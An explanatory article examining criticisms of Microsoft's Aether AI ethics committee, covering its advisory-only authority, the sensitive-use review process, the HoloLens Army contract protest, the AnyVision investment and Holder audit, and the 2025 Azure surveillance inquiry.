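# Criticisms of Microsoft's Aether Committee: advisory power and contested deals

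## How Aether's advice reaches a decision, and who can overrule it

The Aether Committee is Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics. Its members are company staff, including researchers, engineers and specialists in law and policy, who recommend how Microsoft should build AI systems and which uses it should restrict or refuse. Aether advises the company's executives but does not make the final decision, and most criticism of it starts from this limit on its power. Critics say that it cannot stop or change a project without the agreement of the executives who want it, that it works out of public view, and that it gave ethical cover to deals it did not stop. The best-known disputes concern a headset for the US Army, an investment in an Israeli facial recognition company, and the 2023 closing of a separate ethics team, which brought a charge of "ethics washing" (using ethical bodies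 to look responsible without changing conduct).

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page of Horvitz's website. Horvitz has chaired it. He also calls 2017 the committee's first year, and a timeline in Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (2023) gives 2017 as well. Bacchus, in *Microsoft gives up "significant sales" over AI ethics concerns*, wrote in April 2018 that chief executive Satya Nadella had announced the committee's creation the month before, which was more than a year after the founding date on Horvitz's website. The name first stood for "AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research". Microsoft later expanded it to "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research".

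Working groups co-chaired by experts in each subject do much of Aether's work. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a fact sheet from 2020, lists six subjects: sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, the explanation of AI recommendations, reliability and safety, interaction between people and AI, and engineering practice. Several of these groups produced software, such as FairLearn, a toolkit for finding and reducing bias in a model. That work rarely obstructed anyone, unlike the work of the sensitive uses group, which considered whether Microsoft should sell a particular system to a particular customer.

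### From a referral to the Senior Leadership Team

In 2017 the sensitive uses group proposed a test for deciding which projects need special review before release. As Horvitz's website gives it, a use of AI is sensitive if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any one of three things:

- causing a person significant physical or psychological injury;
- damaging a person's legal position or life opportunities, which covers immigration status and treatment by the courts as well as access to credit, work, housing and health care;
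- restricting a person's human rights, such as privacy, freedom of movement or peaceful assembly.

The sensitive-use test only determines which projects somebody has to examine. Microsoft may still build those projects, with or without conditions.

While Aether ran the review, a case that met the test went to the sensitive uses group. Its members studied the project, compared it with earlier decisions and drafted guidance. They took new or difficult cases to the main committee. If questions remained, Aether sent the case to the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives, with a summary and often several options and their tradeoffs. Offering several options makes it harder to tell who overruled whom, because an executive who chooses the most permissive one has not formally rejected anyone's advice.

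*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a unit of Microsoft's online training, describes how the company reviewed one request for facial recognition. A law enforcement agency wanted to use the technology to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee entered all three uses in a central reporting tool. The case went to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on the company's AI rules in addition to an ordinary job. The Champ gathered the facts with the account team, the customer and the Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide AI rules. They then sent all three uses to Aether's sensitive uses group.

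The group would not support using the system in traffic stops, because neither the technology nor the environment around it was mature enough to contain the harm when the system misidentified someone. Microsoft adds that such errors can lead to improper arrests and that studies have found them more common for women and minorities. For the two uses inside prisons, the group agreed to a trial version, or proof of concept, provided that people kept control over the system, the customer trained the staff who would use it, the customer and Microsoft exchanged feedback, and the customer came back before deploying anything beyond the agreed uses.

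The training unit describes the Senior Leadership Team as the body that decides "novel, high-impact cases", but its example mentions no executive. The working group's view settled the matter, as advice will when nobody with more power objects. The critics care most about what happens when an executive wants a sale and the working group does not, which this example does not show.

### The Office of Responsible AI takes over the cases

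Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads the Office. The Office took over the Sensitive Uses review and, with Aether's experts, wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules Microsoft's engineering teams must follow. Aether kept the advisory work on new problems. It runs what Horvitz's website calls Laser studies, in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months studying an emerging technology and report to senior leadership. Two of these studies examined GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release.

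*Governing AI* describes how the review works under the Office. Staff must report any system whose foreseeable use or misuse could meet one of the three criteria, a lower threshold than the "significant probability" in Horvitz's version. The Office's Sensitive Uses team then sorts the cases, reads each project's impact assessment and questions the people building the system. Cases of unusually high impact or novelty go to a Sensitive Uses Panel, which draws experts from engineering, research, human rights, policy, law and customer-facing teams. The review ends with written requirements that the project must meet before it moves forward.

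Aether has no named role in that sequence. The training unit, by contrast, still sends hard cases to Aether's working group. The Panel appears to be that group's successor, but Microsoft's descriptions do not connect the two, so it is unclear how often Aether itself now sees a live case. Aether's formal position has changed. Crampton wrote on Microsoft's blog in May 2023 that Aether and the Office both took part in the Responsible AI Council, an executive body that Smith chairs with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that the Council meets quarterly and that a board committee receives regular reports. It lists Aether as one member of a wider "Responsible AI community", alongside Microsoft Research and the red team that attacks the company's own systems to find faults. Criticism of a deal that Microsoft reviewed after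 2019 therefore applies primarily to the Office.

Microsoft processed just over 600 reviews between July 2019 and May 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,900 since 2019, so about two thirds of all cases arrived after May 2023. More than 450 came between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of those concerned agents or similar systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, so the kind of request that made the review known, in which an outside body asks Microsoft to build it something, is now a minority of cases. Nearly 21% of the custom cases related to health care and life sciences, and 10% to financial services.

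Many published cases end with conditions on the product. Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report, stayed off by default after its review, and a radiologist had to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. Custom Neural Voice can produce a near copy of a real person's voice. Because of the review, Microsoft made customers apply for access and built in a way for speakers to consent. The review process changed both products, but the changes also allowed them to ship.

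### Advice and binding authority

Microsoft and its critics agree on how much formal power Aether has. Microsoft's training material calls the Senior Leadership Team the "final decision-maker" on the most sensitive AI matters and says that Aether "serves an advisory role". Similarly, it says that the Champs are nominated by their leadership teams and focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing".

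The critics' case is strongest for the projects that reviewers send to executives. Reviewers can settle small or familiar requests themselves, but large, new or politically delicate ones go to executives who also answer for the company's revenue and its relations with governments. Aether's advice therefore has the least force where the most money is at stake. Microsoft employees who protested against the Army headset contract in February 2019 asked for an external board with the power to enforce its rulings.

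There are two decent answers to this. The first is that the review now binds product teams, which must meet any requirements the Office gives them, though it does not bind top executives. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under an international reporting scheme, also describes a category of "restricted uses". The Office defines these uses in advance and attaches limits to them, so reviewers need not argue the same case again for every sale. The second answer is that a formal veto might be worth less than it seems. Executives who can appoint a committee can usually replace it or close it, whatever its charter says, and an adviser they listen to may change more than a board they resent. Aether has had access to top executives from the start, since Smith, who is one of them, co-founded it.

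The first answer seems right within its limits, and it rebuts the claim that the whole process is for show. But the employees were complaining about a contract that the company's leaders wanted, not about product teams that ignored the rules. Nothing in the procedure, before or after 2019, obliges those leaders to follow the advice they get on such a contract. Smith's closeness to Aether helps its advice reach him, but it is also a reason to doubt that the committee can judge his decisions independently.

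### What outsiders can check

In February 2019, Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Demand Company End $480 Million Contract With US Army* described Aether as a board of "top executives" rather than independent ombudsmen, acting on tenets that most employees apparently did not know. The employees' letter called the review process "opaque to Microsoft workers". When Gizmodo asked how Aether operated, Microsoft declined to comment and sent a general statement about its work with the military.

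Parts of that description were too harsh. Gizmodo also wrote that Microsoft had no document comparable to Google's AI principles, although Microsoft had published six principles in 2018. And "top executives" fits poorly with a committee that Microsoft describes as researchers, engineers and policy experts. But Gizmodo was essentially right about independence, because Microsoft employs all the members, whether they are executives or researchers.

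Microsoft has since become more open about procedure, and now publishes the three criteria, the route a case takes and the yearly number of submissions. Public accounts name Horvitz, Smith, Crampton and a few others, but it is still hard to establish who the members were at the time of a given decision. Microsoft also doesn't usually publish the advice in a particular case or disclose that executives went against it. Customer confidentiality would explain some of this secrecy, but not the lack of totals, since a count of refusals would not identify any customer.

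Microsoft's standing reply is that the reviews have cost it business. Horvitz first made the claim in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018. "Significant sales have been cut off," he said, according to GeekWire, adding that "this committee has teeth". He said Microsoft had written limits into other sales, including a ban on using its pattern recognition for face recognition. He did not name the customers or products, or say how much the lost sales were worth. When GeekWire asked for more, Microsoft sent a statement about Aether's purpose that did not address the sales. CIO Dive, in an article it later revised to reflect Horvitz's comments, described the lost business as sales to "potential customers". By that account, Microsoft turned down prospective contracts, though "cut off" can suggest that it ended existing ones. Turning down a prospective contract is a smaller sacrifice,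 and outsiders are less likely to notice it.

Smith described actual cases a year later, at a Stanford University conference in April 2019. According to *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, a Reuters report published by VOA, he said that a California law enforcement agency had wanted to run a face scan on anyone its officers pulled over, using cameras in cars and on uniforms. Microsoft concluded that the system would lead officers to hold innocent women and members of minorities more often, because its training data was mostly pictures of white men. "We said this technology is not your answer," Smith said. Microsoft had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated not free, but had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison. A spokesman would not name the customers Microsoft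 had turned down.

Smith's reported remarks did not mention Aether, but in *Governing AI* Microsoft attributes the California refusal to its Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft counts the Office's cases from July 2019, three months after Smith spoke, so the review very probably took place under Aether. This is the best evidence that an objection from Aether's process ended a sale.

The training unit seems to describe the same request in more detail, but the two accounts don't quite match. Both include a refusal for roadside use and an acceptance for use in a prison, and Microsoft calls the patrol request "premature" in both the training unit and *Governing AI*. However, Smith appeared to speak of the police agency and the prison as different customers, while in the training unit a single agency makes all the requests. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft turns down the deal; in the training unit, Microsoft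 explains its concerns and the customer "decided not to pursue" the idea. The dates also don't fit, because a Responsible AI Champ handles the case in the training unit, and Microsoft's 2025 report says the Champions program launched in 2020. Either the unit describes a later request, or Microsoft retold the old one with the newer procedure filled in. If Microsoft retold it, the unit shows how the company wants the process to work but is poor evidence of what Aether did in 2019.

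Microsoft refused one police agency before it had a general rule on police sales. In December 2018 it had stopped short of ruling out such sales. In June 2020, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the announcement came a day after Amazon's one-year halt and in the same week as IBM's withdrawal. The 2020 fact sheet credits Aether with "deliberation and input" on facial recognition, so its advice may have contributed to the decision. The timing suggests that competitors' decisions mattered too, but the two influences can't be separated using the public record.

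The few refusals Microsoft has chosen to publicize show that the process can end in a no, and Smith's examples give reasons specific enough for outsiders to dispute. They don't show how often projects are refused, because Microsoft has an incentive to pick flattering cases. They also don't show that Aether made the difference, since lawyers or sales managers might have dropped the California request on their own once they saw the error rates. None of the examples involves an executive who wanted a deal that the reviewers opposed, so they don't show how such disagreements are resolved. The figure of 1,900 submissions doesn't show whether the advice restrains Microsoft's leaders either. For that, outsiders would need to know how often reviewers advised against a project and how many of those projects went ahead anyway.

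## The HoloLens contract with the US Army and the employees' protest

In November 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract to turn its HoloLens augmented reality headset into combat equipment. HoloLens projects computer graphics onto the wearer's view of the physical world, and Microsoft had promoted it mainly to architects, engineers and other professionals. The Army called its version the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS. Microsoft had to supply 2,550 prototypes in four batches over 24 months, according to Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract*. Fin24, a South African news site, reported that the Army might eventually buy more than 100,000 headsets, which was more than Microsoft had sold in total by then.

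The Army wanted a single device that soldiers could use to fight, rehearse and train, and that would give them "increased lethality, mobility and situational awareness". The procurement documents that CNN Business (2019) quoted also mention targeting and threat recognition. Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before, but this work went further. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an account by the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes a wireless link intended to show the view from a weapon's sight inside the soldier's display, so the headset would help the soldier aim, though it is not itself a weapon.

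### The employees' letter

Some employees had complained about Aether and military work before the Army awarded this contract. In October 2018 an open letter signed "employees of Microsoft" urged the company not to bid on JEDI, a $10 billion cloud computing contract with the Pentagon. According to CRN's *Employees To Microsoft*, the writers cited Microsoft's book *The Future Computed* (2018), which laid out its AI guidelines, and argued that the company's AI ethics committee should review JEDI. But they also called the committee "an opaque ethics body that arbitrates moral decisions," in a passage quoted in The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. In a passage reprinted by Gizmodo, they asked what Microsoft's principles were on violent uses of AI. Microsoft replied that it had already submitted its bid and could not verify who wrote the letter.

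The protest against IVAS followed on February 22, 2019, two days before Microsoft launched the second HoloLens. A group of employees who did not give their names addressed a letter to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Brad Smith, the president. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* printed the full text. They demanded that Microsoft:

- cancel the IVAS contract;
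- stop developing any weapons technology, and publish an acceptable use policy committing the company to this;
- appoint an independent, external ethics review board with the power to enforce that policy and publicly confirm that Microsoft was following it.

More than 50 employees had signed the letter when BuzzFeed News published it, and more than 100 had signed by late that day. Microsoft employed over 130,000 people, so the signatories were less than a tenth of one percent of the staff. Both counts are from the first day, and a petition the year before against Microsoft's work for US immigration authorities had drawn hundreds of names. The small share of staff who signed helps explain why the company's leaders were able to refuse, but it doesn't show whether the complaint was right.

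The employees acknowledged that Microsoft had an AI ethics review process, Aether, but called it opaque and "clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development, as the IVAS contract demonstrates".

### What the contract shows about Aether

The contract shows that Aether's review was weak only if the review was meant to stop weapons work, and nothing in Microsoft's published principles suggests that it was. The six principles (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability) mostly concern how an AI system should be built and run, and none rules out weapons or military customers. A targeting aid could arguably satisfy them if it worked reliably and a commander answered for its use. In a later statement to US senators on Microsoft's behalf, Bill Chappell described the principles as aligned with the Defense Department's own policies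 on responsible AI.

The employees partly conceded this in their second demand, which asked for a ban on weapons work. They would not have needed to ask if Microsoft already had one. They wrote, "Intent to harm is not an acceptable use of our technology," but this was a rule they wanted the company to adopt. Google, by comparison, had dropped out of the JEDI bidding in October 2018, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. A Microsoft reviewer who objected to IVAS would have had no such rule to cite.

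The external board would have faced the same difficulty. The employees wanted it to enforce an acceptable use policy, so its power over weapons contracts would have depended on Microsoft first agreeing to forbid them. If the company had agreed, the board could have caught later breaches and made them public, which Aether could not do.

The employees could have made a stronger argument from Aether's own sensitive-use test, with its criteria of injury and human rights. Eric Horvitz's website lists life, liberty and security among those rights. IVAS did involve AI. In *Strengthening the Role of Digital Technology in Defending the Nation*, his written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Smith (2021) described soldiers using the headset in a hostage rescue, with facial recognition to pick out the hostages and software to identify friendly forces. Because a mistake in either could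 get someone shot, Aether should have examined at least these features under its own criteria, although the criteria did not require it to oppose them.

None of the sources consulted shows whether Aether reviewed IVAS. Horvitz's website does not mention the headset, and Smith and Nadella did not mention a review when they publicly defended military work.

This gap matters because the employees' evidence fits several explanations. Perhaps nobody referred the contract to Aether, in which case the fault lay in how Microsoft identified sensitive projects. Aether may have reviewed it and seen no reason to object, or asked for changes that Microsoft made. Or it may have advised against the contract and been overruled, which would be a clear example of the lack of binding authority that critics complain about. The employees couldn't tell from the contract alone which of these had happened, so in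 calling Aether "not robust enough" they claimed more than they could have known. Their charge of opacity is much better supported, because neither they nor anyone outside the company could find out.

Horvitz's answer for Microsoft when PAX, a Dutch peace organization, asked technology companies about autonomous weapons gives some evidence of how Aether approached military AI in general. WinBuzz quoted him as saying that Aether made recommendations to the company's leaders about "controls and guidelines", including the need to keep a human in the loop for high-stakes AI. PAX did not accept this as an official company position. PAX's *Don't be evil?* named Microsoft and Amazon as companies that had "so far refused to say no to killer robots". IVAS was not an autonomous weapon, since a soldier wore the headset and fired the gun. If Aether worked as Horvitz described, it might therefore have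 asked for safeguards on the recognition software and let the contract proceed.

VentureBeat reported, in an article apparently from May 2020, that Aether also "helped craft internal Department of Defense contract policy". The article summarized research from the University of California, Berkeley that drew partly on interviews with leaders including Horvitz, so some of the information may have come from Aether's own chair. It does not explain what the policy required, when Microsoft adopted it or whether it applied to IVAS. Aether may have helped set the terms on which Microsoft accepted the Army contract if the policy came before November 2018, but a later policy may have been a response to the protests.

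The report suggests that Microsoft involved its ethics committee in military business, but it doesn't show that Aether restrained that business. Critics could even cite it to support their complaint that the committee provides ethical cover, since a committee that helps write the rules for defense contracts makes those contracts easier to justify.

### Smith's and Nadella's defense of military work

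Smith announced Microsoft's position in a blog post, *Technology and the US military* (October 26, 2018), a month before the Army awarded the IVAS contract. He wrote that the people who defend the United States should have the best technology Microsoft creates. His main example was JEDI, which the company had "readily decided" to pursue that summer. He did not mention IVAS or Aether.

Smith argued that civilians control the US military through the executive branch, Congress and the courts, and that the military has dealt with ethical questions about new weapons for generations. He accepted that AI raised serious new questions, including whether weapons should be able to act on their own, but said a company that leaves the defense market has less opportunity to influence how governments answer them.

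The argument about influence is somewhat persuasive, because a supplier learns how the military uses its products and can expect the military to listen to its concerns. It would be more persuasive if Smith had named a military use that Microsoft would refuse. He later told the Reagan National Defense Forum that Microsoft would give the US military "all the technology we create. Full stop", according to MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military*. If that promise is taken literally, an ethics committee could advise on how to build a military product but not on whether to supply it.

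Microsoft first responded to the February letter through a spokesman, who said the company remained committed to supplying the Defense Department, including the Army under this contract. Nadella defended the decision on February 25 in an interview with CNN Business at a trade show in Barcelona. He said Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", and that such a decision should not depend on "arbitrary action by a single company" or on the views of 50, 100 or even 100,000 people inside it.

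Nadella had a point about legitimacy, since voters can remove a government but have no say over Microsoft's executives or its ethics committee, and would have had none over the external board that the employees wanted. But a company does not overrule the government by declining a contract, because the government can look for another supplier.

*Microsoft's Moral Abdication*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticized both Nadella's wording and his reasoning. It argued that Microsoft could hardly "withhold" something it had not yet made, and that the Army was paying it to develop new technology for a military purpose. That is largely right, although the new device was developed from a headset Microsoft already sold. The post's main objection was that selling to a democracy does not excuse a company from thinking about what its product will do. It accepted that Microsoft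 might have considered this and reasonably gone ahead, since IVAS could perhaps help soldiers tell fighters from civilians. Nadella explained why Microsoft sold to the military, but he did not show whether anyone there had weighed such effects or address the employees' question about the value of the review of this particular sale.

Smith had also written in his post that Microsoft would support employees who objected to a project and wanted to move to other work, with help from its human resources staff. The employees answered in their February letter that people can't move away from a project if nobody tells them what it is for. Many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract, believing that it would help people design buildings, learn surgery or play games. The employees wrote that these engineers had now "lost their ability to make decisions about what they work on".

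Nadella called the company "very transparent" about its decision, and it had been open about its general policy, but this was little help to engineers who had already finished their part of HoloLens. No company can warn its staff of every future use of a general-purpose product, but it can tell them in advance which uses it will refuse. The acceptable use policy in the second demand would have done that.

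Smith gave the Senate a much more positive account two years later. He testified that when Microsoft explained its military work and its commitment to AI ethics, employees "almost uniformly" did not object: "They applaud. Literally." He described the IVAS group as an "all-volunteer" team. If so, the offer of other work probably protected people who would otherwise have had to join the project, but it did not help those whose earlier work the project used. Smith was also speaking to a committee that oversees the Pentagon, one of Microsoft's large customers.

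### What became of IVAS

Microsoft did not cancel the contract. In March 2021, the Army moved from prototypes to production under an agreement worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years, with headsets for more than 120,000 soldiers, according to Fortune's *Microsoft wins $22 billion deal making headsets for U.S. Army* (2021). Bass reported in *Microsoft is lost in the metaverse as its AR head leaves* (2022) that, according to people familiar with HoloLens, Microsoft needed the Army's orders to make enough headsets to sustain the product. An ethical objection at that stage would therefore have threatened the whole product line.

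Soldiers' problems with the headset turned out to be a more serious obstacle than the employees' protest. In April 2022, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* found that the Army had never defined how much user acceptance the headset needed, and warned that the Army could waste the full $21.88 billion on equipment soldiers might not want. The Army had bought the headset to increase lethality, but Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* recounts tests that year in which soldiers wearing the first version hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, than with their existing equipment. Some reported headaches, eye and neck strain, and motion sickness.

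The Army ordered a redesign in December 2022, according to its *Integrated Visual Augmentation System 1.2 development task order awarded* (2023). In February 2025 Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to Anduril, a defense technology company that had joined the project the year before. The Army agreed on April 10, according to an Anduril executive cited in Breaking Defense's *Anduril gets green light from Army to take over Microsoft’s IVAS project*. That month the Army also canceled the next operational assessment and ended production, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, put the program's cost at about $1.8 billion. The Army will store nearly 10,000 headsets, except for some it may use for testing.

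There is no documented evidence that ethical objections contributed to this outcome. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that the redesigned version worked better but cost too much to produce at scale, and the Army said it did not field the earlier versions because of soldiers' feedback and poor reliability. The Congressional Research Service suggested that members of Congress consider user acceptance, cost and technical risk, personnel, and security, but did not mention ethics. Microsoft's reasons for leaving are less clear, since it confirmed the transfer without publicly connecting it to the employees' complaints. But by then it had kept the contract for more than six years and filled every production order the Army placed.

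## The AnyVision investment, Eric Holder's audit and the later inquiry into Azure

In June 2019, four months after employees protested against the Army headset, Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12, bought a stake in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company that later renamed itself Oosto. The deal required AnyVision to follow Microsoft's facial recognition principles and gave Microsoft the right to audit its compliance. These conditions looked like a firmer way to act on ethical objections than relying on Aether, which can only advise.

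AnyVision's main product, Better Tomorrow, identifies people in live camera feeds and follows them from one camera to the next. The company described the system as "non-voluntary" because it can pick out people who never enrolled. Its customers included casinos, stadiums and shops. It also supplied face scanners for 27 checkpoints where Palestinians cross from the West Bank into Israel.

Microsoft did not disclose how much it invested in AnyVision, but it must have been less than $31 million. NoCamels' *Facial Recognition Tech Startup AnyVision Closes $74M Funding Round* (2019) reports that M12 and two other new investors joined at the end of the Series A, an early funding round, and that this last part raised $31 million. Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy* gave Microsoft's stake as $74 million, but that was the total for the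 whole round, in which AnyVision (2019) named seven investors, including Bosch and Qualcomm.

### The pledge and the checks before the deal

The principles in the deal were those Microsoft had published for facial recognition in December 2018, which are separate from the six general AI principles it applies to all its products. They were fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Under the last of these, Microsoft promised to protect people's democratic freedoms and not to deploy the technology in "scenarios that we believe will put these freedoms at risk".

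That wording suits a company judging its own sales, but it is harder to apply to a company that Microsoft only partly owned, because someone has to decide whose belief about the risk counts. *Microsoft Divests from AnyVision After Audit into Alleged Mass Surveillance Program* (Weiss, 2020) reports that AnyVision accepted the principles before the deal closed by signing the Portfolio Company Pledge on Facial Recognition. Microsoft later declined to tell NBC News how it defined the principles or how it had verified AnyVision's compliance before investing.

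One sign of an earlier check is a Bloomberg report, relayed in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's M12 invests in AnyVision, a leading facial recognition startup*, that AnyVision had spent a few weeks making sure its policies met Microsoft's ethical standards. But a company with acceptable policies can still have unacceptable customers, and the report does not mention anyone inspecting the places where AnyVision's software was running.

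None of the sources cited here shows Aether reviewing the investment beforehand. Aether probably still ran the Sensitive Uses review in June 2019, and software that tracks people through a crowd would easily have met its human rights criterion. However, Microsoft's accounts of the review describe systems the company builds or sells and leave unclear whether it also covered companies in which Microsoft held shares, so perhaps nobody had to refer the deal for review. Microsoft credits Aether with input on facial recognition policy, so the committee may have had an indirect influence without examining AnyVision itself.

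### The allegations from the West Bank

In July 2019, a month after the round closed, the Israeli press reported that the army was using AnyVision's technology inside the West Bank. Forbes covered the story in August. Microsoft replied in M12's *Response from Microsoft* (2019) that AnyVision had agreed to comply with the principles as part of the investment, but did not address whether AnyVision was complying.

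The most detailed allegations came in October, in Solon's (2019) NBC News investigation, *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?* Solon cited five people familiar with the matter who said that AnyVision's technology powered a secret military surveillance project throughout the West Bank. One said the project was nicknamed "Google Ayosh", with "Ayosh" referring to the occupied territories and "Google" to searching for people. Google had no part in the project.

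Solon also had some evidence that did not depend on anonymous sources. AnyVision had won Israel's top defense prize in 2018 for classified work, and she saw a photograph of the team with a certificate praising its "direct contribution to the prevention of terror attacks". This suggests that AnyVision did more for the army than shorten queues at checkpoints, but it doesn't show how the system worked or how many people it monitored.

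AnyVision's chief executive, Eylon Etshtein, first denied any knowledge of the project, threatened to sue and called AnyVision the "most ethical company known to man". The company then apologized and said it could not speak for any country or institution. Days later it denied any involvement beyond the checkpoints. It also said it had reviewed all its installations against Microsoft's principles and found no violation, but did not explain how it had reviewed them.

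A Microsoft spokesman said that such mass surveillance would violate the company's principles, and that "if we discover any violation of our principles, we will end our relationship." Microsoft then used its audit rights.

### What Holder's team could establish

In October 2019, Microsoft asked Eric Holder, a former US attorney general working at the law firm Covington & Burling, to conduct the audit. *Microsoft asks Eric Holder to audit AnyVision over use of facial recognition* (Solon, 2019) reported that he would lead a team of former federal prosecutors. The team interviewed AnyVision employees and outsiders, read company records and technical specifications, and watched product demonstrations, according to Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank*. *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* (O'Brien, 2020) added that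 the records included accounts and that the team visited AnyVision's premises in Holon, Israel.

The two companies announced the result on March 27, 2020. Holder's team had confirmed that the technology was in use at checkpoints between Israel and the West Bank, as AnyVision had always said. M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) said the available evidence "demonstrated" that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged mass surveillance program and never had. It made a weaker claim about the pledge, saying that Covington "could not substantiate a breach".

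The second claim is easier to defend. Covington acknowledged that legal restrictions on disclosing sensitive information had limited its review in some ways, according to Windows Central. Because the alleged project was classified, these restrictions probably covered the most decisive evidence. Auditors in that position can report that they found no violation, but they can hardly show that none occurred. Weiss did not make this distinction when he wrote that the team had concluded that AnyVision "had not violated" the pledge.

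The audit's finding should still make the allegation seem less likely than it did in October 2019, though it doesn't rule it out. A network of thousands of cameras needs software licenses, engineers and payments, and auditors with access to the accounts had a fair chance of noticing them. The former employees Solon interviewed had also left partly over broken promises about bonuses, which is a reason for some caution about their view of the company.

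The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organization that had pressed for the sale, called the audit "a sham" in its statement *Microsoft divests from the Israeli occupation*. AFSC objected that the checkpoints are not border crossings between two countries, because they stand inside occupied territory and are part of a system that restricts Palestinians' movement. On this view, Holder's team had confirmed the abuse but described it as border control.

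AFSC had identified a real gap in the investigation, though "sham" is too strong a word for one that disclosed its main limitation. The joint statement goes straight from finding no mass surveillance program to finding no proven breach, but the pledge covered more than surveillance. According to Solon, Israelis drive through separate West Bank checkpoints that do not use this face screening, which raises an obvious question about non-discrimination. People who have to pass a scanner to get to work also cannot easily refuse consent. The statement discusses neither point.

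Some of these weaknesses affect any audit that a company commissions of its own affairs. Microsoft chose the auditors and had its reputation at stake in the result, and its venture fund published the findings. This is no reason to think that Holder's team shaded its conclusions, since its members had reputations to protect too. But a client had hired them for a single assignment, and unlike the external board that Microsoft employees had demanded in 2019, they had no power to enforce anything.

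### Why Microsoft sold anyway

Microsoft had promised to end the relationship if it found a violation. It found none but sold its stake anyway. According to the joint statement, minority investments "do not generally allow for the level of oversight or control" that Microsoft has over its own technology. Microsoft also announced that it would end minority investments in all companies that sell facial recognition.

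The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Audit rights help an investor find out what happened, but a minority shareholder usually can't turn away a customer or change a product. Microsoft had negotiated the terms, so it must have known this in June 2019. The main change by March 2020 was that it was getting more criticism for them. AFSC and other groups had organized an appeal by investors and raised the matter at Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting in December.

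The sale changed little in practice. None of the reports mentions AnyVision withdrawing from the checkpoints, and Microsoft gave up whatever influence it had as a shareholder. Microsoft told reporters that its own work on facial recognition would continue, according to iTnews' *Microsoft to divest AnyVision stake, end face recognition investing*. Globes' *Microsoft to sell AnyVision stake* noted that the two companies also cooperated commercially. They did not end that cooperation in their joint statement, where they described commercial relationships as the kind that give Microsoft more control.

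A defender of Microsoft can argue the safeguard worked. The company set conditions before it invested, kept a right to check them, used that right within five months and then adopted a stricter rule than the pledge required. Without the audit clause, Holder's team might never have seen AnyVision's accounts. The new rule was better than the pledge in one respect, because it did not depend on anyone's judgment about a particular customer.

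The critics' reading fits the sequence of events better. AnyVision had publicly acknowledged its checkpoint work by August 2019, when Microsoft was still citing the pledge as its answer. Microsoft ordered an audit only when NBC News was about to publish, or just after. The clause was useful once outsiders had raised concerns, but there is no sign that it prompted Microsoft to investigate on its own. Before the investment, Aether or another reviewer could at least have asked whether face scanning at military checkpoints was compatible with the principles, since that question did not depend on classified information.

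### The Azure inquiry

Microsoft hired Covington again in August 2025, this time to examine a customer, the Israeli Ministry of Defense. The ministry used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage, computing power and AI services. In May, after employee complaints and press reports, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an internal review and an unnamed outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

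On August 6, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day in a separate, customized area of Azure. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* reproduces part of that account. Microsoft said that its terms of service prohibited such use, and it promised to publish Covington's factual findings.

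During the inquiry, workers, former employees and activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, and in late August protesters occupied Brad Smith's office. On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore cut off some of the ministry's subscriptions, but it continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

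Microsoft thus acted without full proof. It gave the ministry a chance to show that the disabled services complied with the terms, whereas the lack of proof in the earlier case had counted in AnyVision's favor. The cut-off also supports part of Microsoft's 2020 statement, that it has more control over a customer than over a company in which it owns a few shares, because Microsoft could switch the services off itself.

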